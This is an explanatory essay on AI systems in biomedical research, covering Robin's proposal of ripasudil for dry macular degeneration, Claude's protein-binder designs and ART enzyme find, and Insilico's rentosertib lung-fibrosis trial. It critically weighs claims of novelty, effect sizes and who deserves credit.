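Robin covers more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist. People give it the name of a disease, and it uses three specialised agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes longer reports, and Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code.

FutureHouse chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in rich countries, for its main test of Robin. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible causes of the disease and proposed a laboratory test for each. It picked a test of phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow and digest material. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, uses phagocytosis to clear away fragments shed by the eye's light-sensing cells, and it does this poorly in patients with the disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers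 and proposed 30 existing drugs that might help.

Robin also ranks its ideas by tournament. A language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged 300 of the 435 possible pairs of drugs, and a statistical model turned the results into a ranking. It used all the results at once instead of adjusting the scores after each match, as Elo does. To make the judge choose as human experts would, FutureHouse had experts compare pairs of Robin's proposals and gave the results to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. Given the same pair twice, the judge made the same choice 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the experts. These figures don't measure whether the experts' opinions were right.

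The agent that chose Robin's steps almost always used the tools in the same order, so the team replaced it with a fixed program.

### Two rounds to ripasudil

Researchers tested the top five proposals from the ranking (four single agents and one combination) on ARPE-19 cells, a laboratory line of human retinal pigment cells. They exposed the cells to a drug for an hour, then for three hours to particles that glow only after a cell has swallowed them. An instrument measured each cell's glow.

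Robin had suggested giving the cells fragments of light-sensing cells to swallow, but the researchers used particles made from *E. coli* bacteria because they were easier to get. The experiment therefore measured how well the cells swallow bacterial material, which may not predict how well they clear the eye's own debris.

One of the five, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Finch analysed the data, and Robin used the results to propose a second set of drugs. The researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor. According to the review *Rho/ROCK Pathway as a Therapeutic Target in Multiple Diseases*, Japan approved ripasudil in 2014 as eye drops for glaucoma.

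The size of the effect is uncertain. Finch found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, but a human analysis of the same data found an increase of only 1.75-fold. According to the preprint, the human analyst also removed background glow, but it describes this glow as minimal and mentions no other difference in method, so the gap remains unexplained. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but the two analyses in the preprint agree only on the direction of the effect.

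It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues used each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. They accept that a proper comparison would need several doses.

### The follow-up gene-expression experiment

After the first round, Robin suggested measuring which genes become more or less active when a ROCK inhibitor increases phagocytosis. Researchers treated cells with the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 and sequenced their RNA, the molecules that cells copy from active genes. A person matched the sequences to genes, and Finch compared gene activity in treated and untreated cells. Because Finch's results can vary from run to run, the team ran the analysis eight times and looked for findings that appeared in most runs.

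The most interesting result was a threefold increase in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps cholesterol and other fats out of cells. Because related genes are already linked to macular degeneration, Ghareeb and colleagues suggest ABCA1 as a possible new drug target. The experiment did not establish that ABCA1 helps the cells swallow more or would help patients. Researchers could test its role in the cells by blocking ABCA1 and seeing whether the drug still works. The abstracts of the preprint and the *Nature* article both present the experiment as an explanation of ripasudil's effect, but the preprint's experiment used only Y-27632.

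### Was ripasudil a new idea?

Ghareeb and colleagues claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. The claim may well be true, but it is narrow. By their own account, other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a different form of the disease in which blood vessels grow abnormally. Robin's search had also turned up a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal pigment cells from human donors. A 2021 study by Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann found that blocking ROCK restored phagocytosis in cells that lacked an important receptor for it. (Finnemann later became a co-author of the *Nature* article.)

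In 2020, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had already reported tests of ripasudil on retinal pigment cells and mentioned macular degeneration as a reason to study those cells. That study was about inflammation, though, so the idea of using ripasudil to improve phagocytosis in dry macular degeneration still appears to be Robin's. Once Y-27632 had worked, a specialist could easily have taken the sensible next step of trying an approved eye drug with the same target.

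Critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, answers that people can debate that, but that it will help patients in the end. Even if the drug works, how obvious the idea was matters for judging how much Robin can discover. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both *Nature* articles as "largely straightforward".

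FutureHouse made more modest claims for Robin in the published paper than in the preprint. In the 2025 abstract, it wrote that Robin had helped to identify "a novel treatment" and could automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". In the 2026 abstract, it called ripasudil and a second compound, KL001, "promising therapeutic candidates" and limited the claim of automation to generating hypotheses and analysing data.

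### Who did what, and how far the drugs are from patients

People chose the disease or question and did the bench work in all four cases. They shared some of the other decisions with the systems:

| | Who designed the test | Who chose what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | People, using standard methods; Co-Scientist helped to choose the cell lines | Oncologists and other experts, from Co-Scientist's top candidates |
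| Liver fibrosis | Peltz's laboratory, which had developed the organoids; Co-Scientist suggested some of the measurements | Experts took Co-Scientist's top three targets, and Peltz added two |
| Bacterial gene transfer | The Imperial team, before they asked Co-Scientist | Nobody needed to, because the team already knew the answer |
| Macular degeneration | Robin proposed it; people changed the particles and wrote the detailed protocol | People took Robin's top five, then ten from its second set |

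Robin had the largest share of these decisions, but it relied on experts to write careful instructions for Finch.

None of the drug results is close to being a treatment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery, and the same caution applies after a first success in cells. A dish of leukaemia cells has no bone marrow, no liver to break down the drug and no other organs for it to damage. Binimetinib shows how much this can matter, since it was extremely potent in the dish but had already disappointed in patients.

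Ripasudil has an advantage because doctors already use it in the eye. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that FutureHouse has also tested its approach in cells taken directly from human retinas. But as a glaucoma drug, ripasudil works at the front of the eye, where it helps fluid drain, while the cells that matter in macular degeneration lie behind the retina. The preprint does not test whether eye drops would carry enough of the drug that far.

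## Proteins and drugs designed by AI

Robin proposed a new use for an existing drug, ripasudil, but software can also design new molecules. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had designed hundreds of small proteins that attach to chosen targets, and that outside laboratories had tested the proteins on sensor chips. Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs that Insilico Medicine designed with software, is further along and has already been through trials in people.

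### How software designs a binder

A binder is a molecule that attaches to a particular protein, called its target. Many medicines work by binding to a protein and blocking it, activating it or delivering something to it. Anthropic's project concerned minibinders, which are small protein binders, in this case 50 to 120 amino acids long.

Specialised AI models do the designing, usually in three stages:

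1. A structure generator proposes a backbone, the path of a protein chain that would fit against part of the target's surface.
2. A sequence model chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone.
3. A structure predictor works out how the finished protein and the target would sit together and gives a confidence score. Designers discard the low scorers.

These models were already very good before Claude used them. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods need tens or hundreds. *Latent-X* (2025) describes one specialised model that produced strong minibinder candidates against every benchmark target its makers tried, with only 30 to 100 designs per target.

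Someone still has to decide which part of the target to bind, get the tools running, set the filters and choose which designs to order. This work takes a specialist days or weeks. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could do it instead.

### A 16,000-word brief

Anthropic's staff chose 16 targets, most of them well studied, and wrote a brief of about 16,000 words. A third of it covered the science, including which tools to consider and how to score designs. The rest explained how to run a long project, such as how to pace spending and supervise sub-agents. The staff revised those parts over several trial runs until Claude could keep working for a day or two.

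The brief did not name a binding site or supply a sequence for any target. Claude researched each target, picked the site, installed the design models, generated and improved candidates, and delivered a ranked list of 30. During the runs, people approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions. They then placed the order for the designs without changing them.

Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made the proteins and measured binding. They did not know which version of Claude had designed a protein or how it had ranked. One target clumped together during the tests, which left 15:

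| Set-up | Designs tested | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets at once, 48 hours | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets at once, 48 hours | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time, 24 hours each | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one at a time, two targets only | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Total | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

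Working on one target at a time gave better results, but each target also had 2.8 times the computing budget, which may explain the difference.

Anthropic combined the two laboratories' readings using a rule it wrote after both had reported. This could have inflated the total of 354 binders, but Adaptyv Bio alone counted 336, so the rule made little difference. Many of the 354 are variants of the same backbone rather than separate ideas. Counting only the best-ranked design from each backbone gives 200 binders out of 809, or 25 per cent.

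The choice of target mattered far more than the set-up. Seventy-two of 90 designs bound to TREM2, a cell-surface receptor, but none of 90 bound to maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth, water-loving surface with little to hold on to. The 14 of 15 targets claimed as successes include one with a single binder and another with three weak ones.

### Was Claude better than human experts?

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), a post for general readers, says that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". But in the technical report, Shanehsazzadeh explicitly does not claim that Claude's designs are better than an expert's would be. Anthropic did not give human experts the same tools, targets and budget.

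The available comparison is with open competitions that Adaptyv Bio had run on six of the targets:

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
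| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude did clearly better than the competition entrants on the first four targets, and the last two are too close to call. But the entrants included non-experts, their budgets differed, and Claude had the advantage of going after them, with a reading list that covered the results of four of the competitions.

For a more tightly controlled comparison, Anthropic had the winning RBX1 entry made again and tested beside Claude's designs. Chemists measure binding strength by the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a lower figure means stronger binding. Claude's best design measured 3.9 nanomolar and the winner 45. The gap is smaller in other measurements of the same two proteins, which give 7.0 for Claude's design when all its data are pooled and 26 for the winner in the original competition. By those figures, Claude's design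 still binds about four times as strongly.

Anthropic also compares Claude's hit rates with the 10 to 15 per cent it calls typical, a figure it calculated from a public collection of designs. The comparison is not very informative, because hit rates ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the target, and the collection covers a different mix of targets.

### What the agent added to its tools

Much of the hit rate was due to the design models. When Claude used the seven main structure generators, each produced binders at rates between 22 and 43 per cent. Claude's first choices bound 49 per cent of the time, well above the average for its lists, but most of the sorting was due to the structure predictors. Claude's rankings closely followed their confidence scores and were no better than those scores at picking out binders.

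Claude's choice of binding sites was also mostly conventional. For ten targets, researchers already knew where a natural partner attaches. On eight of those, at least 91 per cent of Claude's designs aimed at the same site, a sensible choice consistent with the literature.

Claude's clearest contribution was therefore labour and know-how. It ran ten generators and several predictors across many targets in one or two days, without a specialist operating them. Nobody has yet shown that it made better decisions than a simple script would have, because the report includes no run of such a script with the same tools.

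The results on TNFα, a protein that drives inflammation, hint that an agent's choices can affect whether it finds binders. Several earlier design efforts had found none for this protein. Opus 4.8 found 12, from four backbones, while Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, found none. The two models used different generators, which might explain the difference, but each set-up ran only once, so it could also be luck.

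Claude had little warning that its designs for maltose-binding protein would fail until laboratories tested them. Their median confidence score was only slightly below that of its designs for VEGF-A, 60 per cent of which bound.

They also tested only binding. Nobody has determined the structure of any of these designs or shown that one blocks or activates its target. The sequences are new (98 per cent have no close match in the main database of protein structures), but software that generates sequences from scratch can easily produce new ones. Anthropic itself calls a strong binder just the first step towards a drug, and minibinders are not a standard type of medicine.

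### From a ranked gene to a lung drug

Rentosertib is much further along. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years. Nintedanib and pirfenidone, the two standard drugs when the project began, slow the loss of lung function but don't reverse it.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how Insilico used one AI platform to find a target and another to design a molecule against it:

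| Step | What software proposed | What people decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| Target | PandaOmics ranked genes using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes, and scientific text. TNIK came first. | Chose fibrosis, limited the search to one class of enzyme (kinases), and filtered for novelty and for targets a small molecule could block |
| Molecule | Chemistry42 ran 30 generative models, which shared their structures and scores | Chose which pocket of TNIK to fill and specified contacts the molecule should make; had selected compounds made and tested |
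| Improvement | Ren and colleagues' main text does not separate the software's changes from the chemists' | Set out to fix the early compounds, which dissolved poorly and which liver enzymes broke down too fast |
| Animal tests | No role described | Contract laboratories tested the drug in mice and rats |
| Human trials | No role described | Ethics committees approved the trials, and clinicians ran them |

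The filters narrowed the choice of target considerably. TNIK was first on a list that people had already restricted to unfamiliar kinases, and the pocket they chose is the usual one for blocking a kinase. As with Robin's drug, the idea was close to the existing literature. Researchers had linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, and a different TNIK blocker had already reduced a related change in lung cancer cells. But nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF.

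Insilico tested PandaOmics by training it on data from before a cutoff date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up later. This measures how well the software predicts the industry's interests. Whether the drug works is the better test, because the industry is often wrong about targets.

Even if patients improve on rentosertib, TNIK may not be the whole reason. The drug blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase the team measured, but it also affects several others involved in scarring. In support of TNIK's role, Ren and colleagues found that reducing the amount of TNIK in lung cancer cells had effects similar to the drug's.

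Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account, gives Insilico's average time to reach this stage as 13 months from the start of a project, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. That would save roughly one and a half to three years of a process that can take more than ten.

### What 71 patients can show

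After safety tests in healthy volunteers, Insilico began a phase 2a trial, a small early study in people with the disease. Clinicians at 22 Chinese centres gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were getting. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025.

The trial's main purpose was to assess safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the number of patients with adverse events, meaning medical problems that arose during treatment, whatever the cause:

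| Treatment | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Seven of the 18 patients on the most promising dose had a serious event, though groups this small could differ that much by chance. The lead hospital, PUMCH, was generous in reporting "no serious safety issues" in its announcement, *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025).

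The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is 118.7 ml. Combining the two intervals gives a rough margin of error:

$$118.7 \pm \sqrt{87.5^2+95.9^2} \approx 118.7 \pm 130$$

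The true difference could therefore plausibly be anything from a loss of about 11 ml to a gain of about 250 ml. Adjusting for the patients' condition at the start might give a more precise estimate, but these figures don't rule out the possibility that the drug has no effect on lung capacity.

The measurements are noisy. According to *AI Meets IPF*, one placebo patient's readings before treatment differed by more than 600 ml. In a group of 17, an error of that size in one patient would shift the average by 35 ml, more than the decline in the placebo group.

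Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. In *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*, a trial of another drug for lung scarring, the high dose held off the decline in lung capacity until week 10, but by week 26 those patients had lost more capacity than the control group. The trial reported in *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* enrolled 1,177 patients and measured lung capacity after a year.

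Rentosertib now faces a similar test. In July 2026 Insilico announced a phase 3 trial, which Drug Target Review says will treat 320 patients across China for 52 weeks. The main measure will be the yearly decline in lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Full results can't arrive before the second half of 2027, and until then the drug remains experimental. Insilico has also been running a phase 2a trial in the United States, with 60 patients planned, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

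### Consent, approval and responsibility

Better software could shorten some of this work, for instance by choosing doses well or spotting early signs of liver damage, but people would still need to make certain decisions.

Consent is the clearest example of where humans were still needed. The healthy volunteers in rentosertib's early trials agreed in writing to take a drug that might harm them and could not help them. A model might predict very accurately what a volunteer would say, but only the person taking the risk can give consent.

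Approving a drug involves a judgement about values as well as facts. Even if a year-long trial established exactly how much rentosertib slows scarring and how often it injures the liver, somebody would still have to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. Patients need to be able to hold that person to account. Regulators can be challenged in court, and doctors can lose their licences.

Investigators have the same responsibility in the daily work of a trial. Under the protocol *Senicapoc in Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, for another experimental lung drug, the investigator must ask about adverse events at every contact, examine the patient where appropriate, and report serious events as regulations require. Software could ask the questions, but the investigator is still responsible for acting on the answers.

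### Do AI-found drugs succeed more often?

AI-discovered drugs seem to succeed more often than the historical norm in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), an analysis of companies built around AI, found that 80 to 90 per cent of their molecules succeeded at this stage. ProMarket puts the historical norm at about half.

In phase 2, where a drug first has to help patients, the figure was about 40 per cent. The 2024 analysis treats that as normal for the industry, whereas the research firm PitchBook uses an industry average of 29 per cent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The sample is too small to show whether 40 per cent is an improvement. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials, and four successes in ten would be compatible with a true success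 rate between about 12 and 74 per cent.

The phase 1 results seem to show that AI helps to design molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. PitchBook suggests that better choice of targets may explain the results, but a badly chosen target usually shows up in phase 2, when a safe drug fails to treat the disease, and the advantage shrinks or disappears in that phase.

The phase 1 advantage would still bring more drugs to phase 3. If 85 per cent of AI-found drugs pass phase 1 and 40 per cent of those pass phase 2, 34 in 100 reach phase 3, compared with 20 in 100 if only half pass phase 1 and the phase 2 pass rate is the same. ProMarket reported in July 2026 that the first AI-designed drugs were only just reaching phase 3, so they had no track record there yet.

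## Claude's search for new enzymes and the dispute over credit

When Claude designed binders for Anthropic, people had already chosen the targets. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), posted on 23 September, describes a search with a looser goal, which was to look through a huge database for new systems built around one kind of enzyme. It reports that Claude "autonomously discovered" such a system in the DNA of phages. Within days a biologist in Copenhagen said that his team already knew about the system and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. Other biologists doubted that the find was a discovery.

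### Reverse transcriptases and repeats

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and biologists use them to study RNA and to edit genomes. In bacteria, the gene for a reverse transcriptase often sits near a gene for a partner protein and near non-coding DNA, which the cell copies into RNA but does not use to make protein. These neighbours may work with the enzyme, so they are clues to what it does.

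CRISPR, the best-known system of this general kind, helps bacteria resist phages. It includes an array, a stretch of DNA in which one short sequence repeats many times. The repeats are separated by snippets of DNA from viruses that infected the cell's ancestors. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into pieces. Each piece guides a protein to matching viral DNA, which the protein cuts. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides.

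Searches for new systems usually start from a known one. Software collects its relatives and sorts them by features that people chose in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. An expert reading the DNA might notice one, but no expert can read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint behind Anthropic's announcement, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked whether language models could both sort sequences and notice unexpected features.

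### How an agent noticed the array

The brief was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that agents running Claude Mythos 5 divided the search into tasks. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

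The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

An agent made the find during a side investigation, while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. A score for partner proteins would probably have missed the pattern, because the repeats do not encode a protein. This is good evidence that the agent noticed something outside the features it was scoring. Ordinary software can also find repeats if somebody thinks to run it, so the agent's contribution was to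 look there and recognise that the pattern was odd.

A model's remark about how it noticed something may not match what happened inside it. Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and attribute the recognition to particular signals that respond to repeated DNA.

### What the laboratory confirmed

Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim of novelty concerns the array and the partner gene. ART resembles CRISPR in its layout more than in its parts:

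| | CRISPR | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Found in | Mostly bacteria and similar microbes | Jumbo phages |
| Array | Repeats of roughly 30 DNA letters, with a different snippet after each | 3 to 21 copies of a unit of about 200 letters |
| Nearby genes | *cas* genes, including those for the proteins that cut DNA | A reverse transcriptase and a partner of unknown function, but no *cas* genes |
| RNA from the array | Short pieces that differ from one another | Short pieces that differ from one another |
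| What the RNA does | Guides a protein to matching DNA or RNA | Unknown |

Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The phage probably uses these RNAs, since it makes so much of them.

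Nobody has shown what the system does for the phage, and the preprint does not establish that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Biologists could start by testing whether the purified enzyme makes DNA from the array's RNA, and whether a phage without the array still infects bacteria normally.

Work on DRT3, a bacterial defence system, has got much further than work on ART, whose workings nobody can yet describe in similar detail. According to IFLScience, researchers imaged the whole DRT3 complex, which contains six copies each of two reverse transcriptases and a piece of non-coding RNA. One enzyme uses the RNA as a template for new DNA. To the researchers' surprise, the other uses a part of itself that mimics RNA.

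Anthropic argues that ART is promising because only a handful of known systems share its features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That justifies studying ART, but it is weak evidence that ART will lead to a gene-editing tool, because the sample is small and biologists tend to learn most about systems that already looked useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system's usefulness to biotechnology, "if any", was not yet clear.

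### What people did

Anthropic says that its scientists' part was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The preprint describes a larger role. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), it divides the project into two phases, and only the first ran without human intervention. In the second, people directed further analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The work therefore divides as follows:

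| Part of the work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Opened new tasks during the search | Chose the type of enzyme and wrote the brief |
| Searching the database | Did all of it | Built the set-up beforehand |
| Choosing what to pursue | Reduced the candidates to 19 reports | Reviewed the 19 and pursued ART |
| Further analysis | Wrote and ran the code | Directed it |
| Bench work | None | Did all of it |
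| Announcing the result | None | Decided what to claim |

The claim that an agent noticed the array still holds, because that happened before the second phase. But the second phase makes "autonomously discovered" a poor description of the whole project. Amodei's wording, that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely", is more accurate.

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin would give the people more credit. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he says that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise could have helped most in writing the brief and recognising which of the 19 reports deserved laboratory time. Giving the same brief to people without that background, and asking them to choose from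 the resulting reports, would show how much the expertise mattered.

### The Copenhagen team's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says Anthropic's result is "essentially the same finding" as his team's. Mestre first came across these enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He told the *New York Times* that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year, but the team had not published any of this.

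The team had, however, shared it with Claude. Its members regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre's Claude account held parts of his unfinished thesis and unpublished work on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models, but he does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search depended on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Even so, he has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

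Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists have no access to them.

The first part of this reply is compatible with Mestre's account. Anthropic had originally written that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner protein, a claim that covers unpublished work too, but its reply concerns only published work. A-Lab's team had to narrow the word "new" in much the same way. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, which here is Anthropic. But if Mestre's dates are right, Claude was not the first to notice the repeats. The agent's literature search could not have found the Copenhagen work, because it had not been published.

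Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems", although he may have meant the enzymes, which had already been described in print, and not the array. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system that was similar in some ways.

### Could the chats have played a part?

Nobody has published evidence of copying. The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence, because both teams were studying the same known enzymes and could easily have noticed the repeats right beside the enzymes' genes. If Claude's report had repeated a mistake from Mestre's drafts, or an arbitrary choice such as where to start counting a repeat, that would be much stronger evidence.

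The evidence on the other side is also incomplete. Anthropic's denial is specific, but outsiders can't inspect the training data. The internal signals that Yoon and colleagues found suggest that the agent was responding to the DNA in front of it. They do not rule out that something in its training made it more likely to examine that enzyme. (A similar question about a researcher's prompts arose in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.)

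One useful experiment would be to give the same brief to an Anthropic model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first described the repeats to Claude. If that model found the array, the chats would not be needed to explain the result. If it failed, that might only be because older models are less capable. Dated files from Copenhagen would settle who saw the repeats first and whether Mestre's team had also noticed the partner gene.

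Mestre's other suspicion, that a good deal of human knowledge lay behind the search, is easier to support. Anthropic says in its post that one team does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. Counting only the prompt and the bench work therefore leaves out what biologists contributed before the search began, though this does not mean that anybody taught Claude about ART.

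By 7 October, Anthropic had changed how the post appears when people share it. The sharing title no longer included "with CRISPR-like repeats", and a new description said that the system's function was still unknown, as the original text had also said. The headline on the page kept the comparison with CRISPR, and the introduction still said on 28 October that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

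### Is finding an odd cluster of genes the easy part?

Some biologists thought the argument over who was first missed a bigger problem. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London agrees that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, but he thinks it is new that an agent took a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

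CRISPR's history supports both sides. Researchers described its strange repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Noticing the repeats took a tiny part of that time, and for years nobody knew whether the observation mattered, but nobody could have explained the repeats without first noticing them.

The defence of Anthropic's result is that narrowing the field has value in itself. A summary attached to *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, MITテクノロジーレビュー's Japanese version of an *MIT Technology Review* article, makes this point and calls for a clear standard for what counts as a discovery. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who read the preprint for Anthropic, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth following up.

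Reducing 200,000 clusters to 19 reports saves a great deal of reading, but it is useful only if the 19 are better than the leads a biologist would have picked in the same time. One promising system isn't enough to show that, so laboratories would need to follow up the other reports and some of the candidates the agents rejected.

### What it takes to credit a machine

Philosophers also dispute whether AI can make discoveries at all. Duede and Friedman begin *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* with three human cases. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck fragments of the Terracotta Army. In 2004, palaeontologists who had searched the Canadian Arctic for years found Tiktaalik, a fossil link between fish and four-limbed animals. In 1967, Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a doctoral student, noticed a faint, regular signal in the charts from a new radio telescope, which turned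 out to come from the first known pulsar. Most people would say that the palaeontologists and Bell Burnell made scientific discoveries and the farmers did not.

A natural explanation is that a discoverer needs competence in the field. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini defends a similar condition and adds that discoverers need some insight into their own competence. On this view, present AI systems do not qualify. Duede and Friedman reply that Bell Burnell would not qualify either. She was only in the second year of her doctorate, could not explain the signal, and learned its significance from others.

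They propose instead that a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. The palaeontologists bridged a gap that biologists already knew about. Bell Burnell revealed a new one, because she saw that the signal was unlike the rest of the sky and collected more data on it. The farmers hit the pottery by accident, and archaeologists worked out that it needed explaining.

By this standard, the agent behaved much more like Bell Burnell than like the farmers. It picked out an irregularity, then counted, compared and searched the literature to see whether anyone had explained it. It didn't need to know what ART does, because the standard only requires revealing a gap.

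It is hard to decide what counts as a gap. Duede and Friedman suspect that the answer depends on why somebody wants to call an episode a discovery, so the biologists' objection could still hold. If databases contain thousands of unexplained gene clusters, one more may not reveal much. The pulsar was a new kind of object in the sky, but ART could turn out to be a minor variation on something familiar. Until somebody finds out what ART does, it is too early to call it an important discovery.

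Mestre's claim is another test of the proposal. Duede and Friedman also discuss an AI system that found a better rule for packing items into bins when the sizes of later items are unknown. They credit the AI because the researchers "could not have gotten there alone". If the Copenhagen team did find the repeats first, ART does not meet that standard. But the standard seems too strict for this kind of discovery. Bell Burnell deserves credit for noticing the pulsar even though another student watching the same charts might have noticed it. Claude's find could likewise be a genuine independent discovery even if it was not the first.

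Claude wrote code for the Copenhagen team, but nobody credits it with discovering the jumbotrons. It also wrote code in the second phase of Anthropic's project, where people directed the analysis. The case for crediting Claude therefore rests on the first phase, when, by Anthropic's account, nobody told it which enzyme to examine or told it to look for repeats. Claude deserves credit for noticing the array, but much less for establishing that the array produces RNA, which took laboratory work.

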